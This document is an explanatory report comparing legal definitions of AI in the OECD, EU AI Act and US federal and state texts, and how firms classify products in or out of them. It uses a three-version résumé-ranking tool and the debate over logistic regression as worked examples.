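# Statutory definitions of AI and how firms label products in or out of them

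## What a legal definition of AI decides, and who applies it first

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to products that meet their definitions. The firm that makes such a product, and often the firm that uses it, takes on duties such as testing, record-keeping and telling people that software helped to judge them. Products outside the definition don't carry those duties, though general law on discrimination, privacy and fraud still applies. The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. In the United States the rules come mostly from states and cities. Colorado regulates software used in decisions about people, California regulates the developers of the largest models, and New York City regulates hiring tools.

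Many of these laws borrow their wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. The OECD and the EU currently define an AI system as, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Nearly all state bills now start from an OECD definition, according to *AI Policy Defined*, a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The laws also divide duties between two parties. The provider (called the developer in American statutes) builds a system, or has it built, and supplies it. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer does when screening applicants.

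### The layers of coverage

Coverage depends on several questions asked in order, and a "no" to the first makes the rest irrelevant. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out the order for high-risk systems, which carry the AI Act's heavier duties because of their intended use. The firm first asks whether the product is an AI system. It then establishes the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states in instructions, marketing and technical documents. It compares that purpose with a list of product laws, such as those on medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. A system on the list of sensitive uses may still qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3) of the Act, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. Finally, the firm checks the timing, because a system already on the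 market before the duties begin can remain exempt as long as its design stays the same.

American state laws apply a similar series of tests. Colorado's original statute, which the legislature has since replaced, began with a definition of AI. The next test was whether the system was a substantial factor in a "consequential" decision, such as one about a loan, a job or a home. The statute then listed exempt technologies, which according to MultiState included calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters.

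A provider's duties depend on whether it treats its product as exempt or as not an AI system at all. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider that relies on the EU exemption must write down its assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to an authority on request. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, shortened the registration form but kept all three duties. A provider that concludes its product is not an AI system has none of them. Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether the firm is breaking the law or was never covered, which researchers call null compliance.

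The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. So in December 2026, European firms are classifying products before these duties bind them.

### Technique, use and scale

Legislators can base a definition of AI on three main things. One is the technique used to develop the software. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, covered software developed with any method on an attached list, which ranged from machine learning to general statistical procedures.

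Another is use, meaning the decision the software affects. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses because of how a score affects the borrower. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), once a product counts as an AI system, whether it is high-risk depends on its field of application, not its architecture.

Scale is the newest basis, added because of general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Because no single use describes these models, the AI Act regulates them by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Capability is hard to measure in a statute, so legislators use something easier to count. California's law on frontier models is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, with added duties for developers above a set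 annual revenue. Critics call such thresholds a proxy that firms can game.

Most laws combine these bases, and a product can pass on one and fail on another.

### Five technical terms and one example

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in full, such as "if the applicant holds a licence, add ten points". In machine learning, people choose a general form of calculation and a program sets its details from examples. Setting those details is called training, and the result is called a model.

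Logistic regression is a simple and old case, common in credit scoring. It turns facts about a person into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as years of experience, and each b is a weight learned in training. Suppose training gives a starting value of −3, a weight of 0.3 for each year of experience and a weight of 1.2 for holding a licence. An applicant with six years and a licence gets −3 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 0, which the formula converts to a probability of 50%. Without the licence, the sum is −1.2 and the probability is about 23%.

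A language model predicts which piece of text is likely to come next, using weights, often billions of them, set by training on very large amounts of text. By repeating that prediction, it can write summaries, answers or appraisals. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. Statutes express training compute in powers of ten, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

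*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) ranks techniques for turning inputs into outputs by how much data shape the process. Data play no part in fixed rules. In logistic regression, people choose the formula and fit its coefficients to data. Higher-ranked techniques use data to choose among formulas or construct the decision logic, and in a language model data also determine how the system represents its input. The ranking is technical and does not settle which techniques a legal definition of AI covers.

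The running example is a résumé-ranking tool that a software vendor sells to employers. An employer uploads the résumés for a vacancy, and the tool returns them in order of score. A recruiter reads the list from the top and decides whom to interview. The tool does not reject anyone by itself. It comes in three versions.

Version A is a points table written by hand. The vendor's staff and two experienced recruiters agreed to award two points for each year of relevant experience, ten for a required licence and five for a degree in the field. They did not consult records of past hiring. The program adds up the points, and the table changes only when someone edits it.

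Version B uses the same three facts about each applicant, but their weights come from a logistic regression that the vendor fitted to several thousand past applications, each marked "hired" or "not hired". People chose the facts and the formula. The score is the estimated probability that earlier recruiters would have hired this applicant. The weights stay fixed after delivery unless the vendor fits the model again.

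Version C sends the full résumé and the job advertisement to a language model that another company trained. The vendor wrote only the instruction, which asks for a one-paragraph assessment and a score from 0 to 100. The vendor set no weights, does not know how much compute the training took, and may get slightly different answers if it submits the same résumé twice.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a scoring system's numbers were chosen by a person or derived from data. Poretschkin shows a credit scorecard in which a monthly income above 10,000 adds 5 points and two or more late payments subtract 29. Lenders often produce such scorecards with logistic regression and partly automated grouping of the values, though the result looks like a table that a loan officer drew up. To find out how the numbers were set, an inspector needs the development records, which the vendor holds.

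### Definitions that catch too much or too little

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), later revised to take account of the 2021 EU draft, is the fullest academic treatment of how to set the scope of AI regulation. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's aim. This violates proportionality, the EU principle that public action must not exceed what its objective requires. An under-inclusive definition leaves out cases that do need regulation, which makes the law ineffective. Schuett requires a definition to avoid both faults and meet four other requirements, then compares how well existing definitions of "AI" and definitions based on a technique, a use or a capability meet all six.

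| Requirement | "AI" | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible as technology changes | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett acknowledges that these verdicts are one lawyer's judgment. He concludes that legislators should not use the word "AI" to set a law's scope. Instead, they should name the risk they want to reduce and combine several elements, as in a rule on police use of facial recognition based on a particular kind of machine learning. One objection is that courts apply vague words all the time. Schuett answers that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving judges to interpret it only passes the same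 problem to them.

There is good evidence that overly broad definitions of AI cause practical problems. In 2017 New York City set up a task force on its use of automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the working definition might include spreadsheet formulas (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), and the task force spent much of its eighteen months deciding what to count. The EU's 2021 draft drew the same complaint. Its definition covered almost all existing and future software, according to *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), which was written by people who teach AI and advise companies on it.

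Industry complains less about definitions that cover too little. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of public lists of government algorithms, warns that a definition that leaves out rule-based automation also leaves out fixed scoring and eligibility systems that may carry substantial risks. A bad points table harms the person it denies a benefit, even if a human wrote it.

One of Schuett's own examples shows how hard it is to sort systems by technique. Schuett suggests that hiring software built on simple statistics carries different risks from hiring software built on supervised learning, which the paper defines as learning a function from labelled examples. Version B fits both descriptions, because it uses a very simple statistical formula and learned its weights from applications labelled "hired" or "not hired". If earlier recruiters favoured one group, B may well repeat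 that preference.

Legislators have followed the advice in part. A few leave out the word "AI". MultiState's *What Is AI?* notes that New York outlawed sexual deepfakes by adding images "created or altered by digitization" to an existing offence. The EU kept its list of sensitive uses and a general definition of an AI system, but deleted its list of techniques. Schuett had called the term an empty shell in the 2021 draft because the two lists determined what the law covered. Without the list of techniques, the law's scope depends much more on the general definition.

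### The firm classifies first

In most cases, the company that sells or uses a product is the first to apply these tests to it, which is called self-classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the provider responsible for assessing whether its system is meant for a high-risk use, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

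Regulators rely on the firm partly because it knows how it built the product and decides what the product is for. Checking every piece of software before sale would also take far more staff than regulators have, and the July 2026 amendment gives the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The drawback is that firms must fill in what the law leaves abstract. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines set out a specific method for calculating risk.

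Even well-meaning staff find the task hard. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of one very large industrial company a web questionnaire covering the Act's categories. The eleven they watched classifying real projects often struggled to tell whether their product met the definition of an AI system. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. The sessions took place before the Commission published its guidance on the definition in February 2025, so some of the confusion may have eased. Some participants also misclassified systems because they pictured hypothetical misuse instead of the intended use. Since such mistakes can be honest, a wrong label is weak evidence of bad faith.

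But firms have reasons to prefer that their products fall outside the definition. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects estimates, made before the 2026 simplification, that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems or add up to 17% to development costs. Coverage also obliges a firm to create records that a regulator or claimant may later use against it. These are motives for labelling out, which means describing or arranging a product so that it falls outside a definition. Labelling out can be lawful, and sometimes the firm is right that the definition doesn't cover its product. The Act's top fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, gives firms a reason to stay within the letter of the law when they label out. The paper found little documented avoidance of the Act and argues largely from precedents in other fields, such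 as a carmaker that designed a vehicle to count as a light truck.

Investors and customers create the opposite pressure. Many will pay more for a product with AI in it, which tempts firms into AI washing, the practice of claiming that a product uses AI when it uses none or far less than advertised. Within one company, the sales team may want the AI label on a product while the legal department wants to avoid it. Under the AI Act, the two cannot easily describe a system's purpose differently, because sales material counts as evidence of its intended purpose. The European Commission warns in its draft that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help if the provider's examples and product positioning promote them.

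## Comparing the general definitions of AI word by word

Five general definitions of AI matter most in Europe and the United States. Four of them are versions of one text, which the OECD adopted in May 2019 and revised in November 2023. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act follows the revised text, while a US federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), still has the 2019 wording. The fifth, section 238(g) of the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, is older and much looser.

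### The five texts

Congress wrote section 238(g) in 2018 for the Department of Defense. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a 2026 commentary by Mark Dalton of the think tank R Street, reproduces it. The section gives five alternative descriptions of AI:

1. a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience
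2. a system that solves tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action"
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human"
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task"
5. a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals

A product needs to fit only one of these. The section introduces them with the word "includes", so a product that fits none may still be covered. Dalton thinks the breadth suited a department that wanted a shared vocabulary and a basis for budget requests. It works less well for regulation. The fourth description could cover basic statistical models or rule-based software, and the section does not define how much human oversight is "significant".

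The OECD's 2019 definition, which Aspen Digital also reproduces, covers any machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" and can produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real or virtual environments". A separate sentence adds that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

Congress copied the core sentence into a 2020 statute on AI research, and it now appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). Congress left out the sentence on autonomy and added its own, under which AI systems use inputs to perceive their environments, abstract those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models "to formulate options for information or action".

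In 2023 the OECD revised its definition to say that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and does so "for explicit or implicit objectives". It also added "content" to the list of outputs. According to an OECD post on the changes, one purpose was to align the definition with rules then being negotiated in the EU and Japan. In *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*, Digital Watch expected the EU to adopt the wording, and it largely did. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act differs mainly in where it puts autonomy and adaptiveness.

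| Element | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | EU Article 3(1) | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Section 238(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "human-defined" | Goals only in description 5 |
| Core activity | Can make outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | Can make outputs; uses "model inference" | Any one of five descriptions |
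| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | No list |
| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "real or virtual environments" | Not mentioned |
| Autonomy | Separate sentence | Separate sentence | Inside the core sentence | Not mentioned | One route, in description 1 |
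| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Separate sentence, as something that varies | Optional ("may exhibit") | Not mentioned | Learning is one route, in description 1 |
| How the model arises | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "in an automated manner" | Not mentioned |

### Which text US federal documents use

Executive orders and the memoranda that carry them out do not all take their definition of AI from the same statute. Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), used section 238(g) only "as a reference point" and left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to supply any further definitions agencies needed.

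President Biden's order 14110 of October 2023 instead used the definition in 9401(3), a few days before the OECD replaced the wording that Congress had copied. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, but order 14179, which he signed three days later, uses the same definition (White House, 2025).

OMB went back to section 238(g). Its main memorandum on how agencies use AI, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), adopts the five descriptions and adds four notes on how to read them:

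- AI includes machine learning of every kind, and generative AI.
- AI does not include systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", or systems that learn "solely by repeating an observed practice exactly as it was conducted".
- No system is too simple to qualify, whatever its number of parameters, type of model or amount of training data.
- A system can qualify with or without autonomy, and with or without human oversight.

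These notes matter more in practice than the statute, because they answer the questions that Dalton found open.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) takes its definition of an "AI system" from the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 statute that excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. Before agencies apply the exclusion, OMB tells them to check whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests spellings would likely be excluded, but one that an agency uses mainly for its AI functions likely would not.

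That exclusion gives vendors a reason to bundle AI tools with other software. A stand-alone résumé ranker has no substantial purpose besides ranking. A vendor that sells the same ranker inside a personnel suite with payroll and leave calendars has a better argument that the exclusion applies, though OMB's example suggests that an agency buying the suite mainly for the ranking would still be covered.

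OMB also uses a narrower term, "large language model", where a policy concerns only chatbots and similar products. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) cites a July 2025 order that defines the term as a generative model, trained on "vast, diverse datasets", that can answer a user's prompts in natural language.

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Agencies unsure whether to report a use "should err on the side of inclusion", according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). They report common office uses, including AI tools in word processors, in a short collective list instead of individual entries. An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice on its website. Unlike the AI Act, the federal rule therefore makes public an agency's conclusion that it uses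 no AI, although outsiders still can't see the reasoning.

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws, does not define AI. President Trump signed it on 11 December 2025 to replace what it calls a patchwork of state regimes with one "minimally burdensome" national standard. It creates a Justice Department task force to sue states, directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and threatens those states' eligibility for some broadband funds. It also calls for a federal bill to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions that include child safety and the states' own use of AI. The order names Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as a target. Without a definition, it is unclear whether a "State AI law" includes a statute that never refers to AI by name, such as New York's ban on sexual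 deepfakes.

### What the states copied

Early state bills defined AI in widely different ways. In 2023 a Michigan bill repeated the OECD's 2019 core sentence, according to MultiState. A Rhode Island bill covered "any technology that can simulate human intelligence", a phrase with no obvious limit. A New York bill regulated an "automated system", which its introduction summed up as one "making decisions without human intervention". That phrase alone would exclude all three versions of the résumé tool, because a recruiter makes the decision, but the bill's full definition was longer and mentioned AI techniques.

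Later statutes moved towards the OECD's 2023 text, with small edits. Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, covered any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs". It kept the OECD's four kinds of output and dropped the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. Texas used nearly the same words in HB 149, its 2025 AI law. A vendor in Texas can't take its tool outside the definition by arguing that the tool has no autonomy, since the definition doesn't mention autonomy.

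California's AB 2885, also from 2024, is a looser copy. It covers an "engineered or machine-based system" that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer how to generate outputs. It doesn't list types of output, so any output that can influence a physical or virtual environment is enough. But it puts autonomy in the core sentence, so a firm can at least argue about it.

None of the three states adopted the federal code's definition, which refers to human-defined objectives and lists three steps. Two different definitions can therefore apply to the same product if a vendor sells it to a federal agency and to employers in Texas.

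### The changes that affect coverage

**Objectives.** The OECD dropped "human-defined" because developers do not always program a system's objectives directly. Its post gives the example of ChatGPT, whose objectives came partly from imitating human text and partly from people's ratings of its answers. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could argue that no human had defined its language model's objectives. The revision removes that argument, which was never strong for a finished product because someone nearly always decides what the product is for. The OECD still holds that an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human. The change matters most for a general-purpose model that its developer supplies for no particular task.

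**"Infers"** is the most important addition and the hardest to apply. Under the 2019 text, a system only had to be able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which a spreadsheet arguably can. The new verb adds a condition on how the system produces its outputs, but the OECD explains it so broadly that it may exclude very little. In its post on the changes, the OECD says a system infers when it computes an output by passing an input through "one or more models and underlying algorithms". Input can include rules as well as data, and people can supply either.

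In March 2024, the OECD published an explanatory memorandum to state what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its own recommendation, which is not a law (OECD, 2024). An accompanying post on its website, *What is AI? Can you make a clear distinction between AI and non-AI systems?* (2024), summarizes the main points. Inference normally means the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output, but the memorandum extends the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" to the building phase, when developers derive a model from data or other inputs. This helps in applying the definition to software that stopped learning before delivery. It also means a firm cannot classify its product by looking only at how the product runs.

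**Autonomy and adaptiveness.** In the OECD's text, autonomy and adaptiveness vary from system to system, and a system with very little of either can still qualify. The OECD reworded the sentence because readers might take "operate with varying levels" to mean one system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU kept nearly that phrase and moved it into the core sentence of its definition. An AI system under Article 3(1) is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so a vendor can argue that a tool with no autonomy fails the test. The same argument does not work for adaptiveness, which a system only "may" exhibit, so a product whose weights never change after sale can still be an AI system in the EU. A vendor cannot rely on a lack of autonomy under OMB's notes, because they expressly include systems that are "not autonomous".

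**Content.** The OECD added "content" to make clear that its definition covers generative AI. It regards content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it thinks the older wording already covered text and image generators. Order 14110 is consistent with this view, since it used the older wording and still classed generative AI as a kind of AI model. A firm would probably struggle to argue that an image generator falls outside 9401(3) because it makes no predictions or recommendations.

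The remaining change, from "real" to "physical" environments, has no practical effect on coverage. The OECD made it because virtual environments are real too.

### The three résumé tools under the OECD and federal texts

**Version C**, which sends each résumé to a language model, fits all of these definitions. The model infers its answer from the résumé and the job advertisement. The written assessment is content, and the score is a prediction or recommendation. The vendor's instruction supplies a human-defined objective, so Version C also meets the older wording. It qualifies even though the vendor trained nothing, because none of the definitions depends on who built the model.

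**Version B**, the logistic regression, easily fits the OECD's 2023 definition. Its weights came from data, and the memorandum lists "simple classifiers" among systems with explicit objectives. OMB's reading of section 238(g) also covers B. B has only four learned numbers, the starting value and three weights, but OMB says no system is too simple to qualify.

B's vendor might argue that B falls under OMB's exclusion for systems that repeat an observed practice exactly, since B learned from past recruiters' decisions. That exclusion fits a program that records a clerk's keystrokes and replays them. But B scores applicants no recruiter has seen, so it does more than repeat past decisions.

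The federal code is less clear about product B. One of the code's three steps is abstracting perceptions into models by automated analysis. The vendor did that once, before delivery, and the copy on the employer's computer only multiplies and adds. B therefore meets the definition only if the steps include development as well as the running product. That reading is more sensible, because the alternative would exclude most machine learning products whose makers fix the weights before sale. But the statute has no equivalent of the OECD's note on the building phase, so a vendor could contest it.

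**Version A**, the handwritten points table, gets different answers from different texts, and sometimes from the same one.

Under the federal code, A satisfies the core sentence because it is machine-based, people set its objective, and it makes recommendations. It does not satisfy the three steps, because people wrote the table without any automated analysis. Congress did not say whether the steps are conditions or only a description of typical systems. Treating them as conditions seems better, since the added sentence would otherwise have no effect. If they are conditions, A is not AI.

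Under section 238(g) alone, A arguably qualifies as a technique "designed to approximate a cognitive task", because it stands in for a recruiter's judgment. Under OMB's notes it does not, because human-defined rules determine everything it does. The notes apply only for the purposes of OMB's memorandum, so another body using section 238(g) could reach the opposite conclusion about the same table. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions, and high-impact AI requires testing and impact assessments. The memorandum does not require a federal employer that buys A to do either.

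It is least certain whether the OECD's text covers A. Several of the OECD's explanations favour coverage: developers can build models by hand, people can supply rules as input, and a rule such as "If the traffic light is red, stop" can contain an implicit objective. In its post, the OECD also treats Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as AI even though engineers gave it the rules of the game. But Deep Blue found good moves by reasoning far ahead through possible games, whereas A adds three numbers. If adding points counts as inference, a spreadsheet that totals exam marks is probably an AI system too, which few legislators intend.

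The post leaves such cases open. It finds "no clear red line" between AI and other software, and says that users of the definition may need extra criteria to narrow it for a particular context. OMB did this for federal agencies with its exclusion for human-defined rules. The European Commission has tried to do the same for Article 3(1) through guidelines.

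## Separating AI from ordinary software under EU law

The AI Act requires the European Commission to explain how Article 3(1) applies in practice, which it did in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and issued the final text, C(2025) 5053, on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding. They draw heavily on recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble. Recitals create no rules of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

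### The seven elements

The Commission splits the definition into seven elements. According to the law firm Reed Smith, each mandatory element must appear at least once in a system's life, but does not have to appear during both development and use.

1. **Machine-based.** Anything that runs on a computer passes.
2. **Autonomy.** This is a necessary condition, but a system meets it if a person enters the data and the software works out the result. Only software that people operate manually throughout clearly fails.
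3. **Adaptiveness.** This means learning during use, and it is optional.
4. **Objectives.** A goal that the developer wrote into the code counts, and so does one that an observer could only deduce from the system's behaviour.
5. **Inference.** The Commission calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition".
6. **Outputs.** One of the Commission's examples of a recommendation is a candidate to hire.
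7. **Influence.** The outputs must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The Commission sets no minimum effect.

Most elements of the AI Act's definition exclude very little software. In her August 2026 paper *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada points out that tax calculators and rule-based spell-checkers are also machine-based, have objectives and produce outputs with some influence. In her analysis, only autonomy and inference could separate AI from other software, and neither has a clear threshold. Since the Commission requires so little autonomy, the distinction depends almost entirely on inference.

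Recital 12 uses "inference" for both obtaining outputs from inputs, which almost any program does, and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mostly happens while a system is being built. Like the OECD, the Commission applies the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to this building phase.

Two families of techniques count. The first is machine learning, including supervised learning from labelled examples. The Commission's example is a spam filter that learns from emails marked "spam" or "not spam". The second is logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which software draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. This family includes early medical expert systems, which reasoned from a patient's symptoms towards a diagnosis.

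Recital 12 also sets a lower limit on what counts as AI. Inference must go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and the definition should not cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The most useful question when classifying a product is therefore whether people defined all of its decision rules.

### The four groups outside the definition

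The Commission lists four groups of systems that may fall outside.

| Group | Commission's reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimisation | They make a calculation more efficient without changing how the system decides | Machine learning that approximates cloud processes in a weather simulation; traffic prediction that helps a satellite network share out bandwidth |
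| Basic data processing | They follow fixed human instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage | A database search for last month's customers; an ordinary spreadsheet; a sales dashboard |
| Classical heuristics | They apply predefined rules of thumb instead of learning from data | A chess program that uses the minimax method |
| Simple prediction | A basic statistical rule can match their performance | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average; always predicting a share's historical average price |

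The first group is surprising because it includes machine learning. The Commission accepts that some excluded systems infer "in a narrow manner", but it considers them too limited in how they analyse patterns and adjust their output. It also rejects any automatic determination, so a firm can't treat the table as a safe harbour and still has to assess its own product.

The chess example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. A minimax program looks ahead through possible moves, assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. This is a search method, which paragraph 39 lists among the logic-based techniques that count as AI. Paragraph 48 excludes the program because it does not learn from data and may adapt poorly. But logic-based systems do not need to learn from data to count as AI, and adaptiveness is optional. The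 OECD, by contrast, counts Deep Blue as AI.

Expert systems pose a similar problem. Paragraph 39 gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, while paragraph 55 refers in passing to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Commission does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart.

### Whether paragraph 42 excludes logistic regression

Paragraph 42 matters most commercially because it mentions linear and logistic regression, which lenders and insurers use every day. Its wording allows two readings.

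Banks and insurers read the exclusion in the Commission's guidelines as covering regression itself. On the other reading, it covers only systems that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, and regression is an example of what those systems speed up. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) took the second view in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published the day after the draft guidelines. It cited paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models". ICCL concluded that the Act covers a regression used to decide whether someone qualifies for benefits, because such a regression is a decision-making model. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude the methods that speed up regression.

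The text better supports ICCL's position. The heading and examples concern faster or more efficient computation, and logistic regression is strictly a model that developers fit using an optimisation method, rather than an optimisation method itself. The banks still have an argument, because it would be odd to exclude software that approximates a regression but cover the regression itself. The Commission also says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which makes more sense if it had regression in mind.

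The banks' reading is hard to reconcile with paragraphs 32 to 34. Version B of the résumé tool learned from labelled applications, just as the spam filter in the Commission's example learned from labelled emails. Spam filters can use logistic regression too.

B's vendor could instead try the exclusion for simple prediction. The Commission's examples of this exclusion all amount to averages or similarly trivial estimates. If employers hired a fifth of past applicants, a tool based on that average would give every new applicant a 20% chance, so it could not rank them as B can. But the Commission does not define a "basic statistical learning rule", so the vendor has some room to argue.

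Lawyers objected to this distinction soon after it was published. *How many neurons must a system compute* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) calls it arbitrary to exclude a simple statistical model while covering a neural network that performs nearly identical computations. The computations can even be the same, since a neural network with a single unit and the usual S-shaped function is a logistic regression.

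### The same ranking with a different legal answer

Take a vacancy that needs no licence, so that only experience and a degree count. Suppose that fitting Version B to past applications gives this formula:

z = −3 + 0.4 × years + 1.2 × degree

"Degree" is 1 for applicants with a degree and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with five years and a degree gets z = −3 + 2 + 1.2 = 0.2. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55. An applicant with six years and no degree gets z = −0.6 and a probability of about 0.35.

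Version A, the handwritten table, gave two points for each year and five for a degree. Suppose the recruiters raise the degree to six points because they think it deserves more. The first applicant now gets 16 points and the second gets 12. A's total now equals 5 × (z + 3) for every applicant, and B's probability rises with z, so the two tools rank any list of applicants in the same order.

A and B may be classified differently even though an applicant ranked last by both would see no difference between them. A is probably not an AI system, because people chose every number in it and the program follows their rules. Although it encodes recruiters' knowledge, it only adds numbers and doesn't reason with that knowledge as an expert system would. B is an AI system on the better reading of the guidelines and ordinary software on the banks' reading.

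If the vendor had instead privately fitted a regression and rounded its weights to get the same table, the rules would no longer come "solely" from people, because the numbers would have come from data.

Version C raises none of these doubts. The Commission names language models as an example of machine learning.

### How the definition narrowed, and who asked for it

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered regression, because its list of AI techniques included three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. In September 2021 the insurers' federation, Insurance Europe, objected that the definition would catch statistical methods that insurers already used and was much wider than the OECD's, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Insurance Europe publishes its response to the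 European Commission consultation* (2021).

During the negotiations, insurers asked for a definition closer to the OECD's (Insurance Europe, *Key messages in view of the ongoing trilogue discussions*). Legislators largely adopted that approach and deleted the list of techniques. Recital 12 kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but dropped statistical approaches. Dropping them only slightly helps lenders argue that logistic regression falls outside the definition, because a logistic regression that learns from labelled data is also machine learning.

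Lenders wanted a more explicit exclusion. In January 2024, after the political agreement on the Act, seven associations of lenders and credit-data firms suggested one in *Understanding Credit Scoring* (European Banking Federation, 2024). In a proposed recital, the European Parliament had warned that simpler techniques, such as decision trees, might also need regulation, "in particular when" firms combined them with machine learning. The associations added linear and logistic regression to the simpler techniques and changed the phrase to "in particular only when", which would have excluded regression used on its own. The final recital 12 does not include this exclusion or mention regression.

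The lenders therefore turned to the guidelines. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported in December 2024 that the Commission had told member states it considered logistic regression to be AI. That month the Institute of International Finance, a global industry association, argued for excluding linear regression, deterministic models and even supervised machine learning, which would have removed the Commission's own spam filter from the definition (IIF, 2024).

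On 5 February 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute among the Commission's departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The draft appeared the next day. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, described it as excluding regression "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks".

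This history is the strongest evidence for the banks' reading of paragraph 42. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. It also admits that the treatment of long-established statistical models is still open to interpretation.

### What long use implies for credit and insurance

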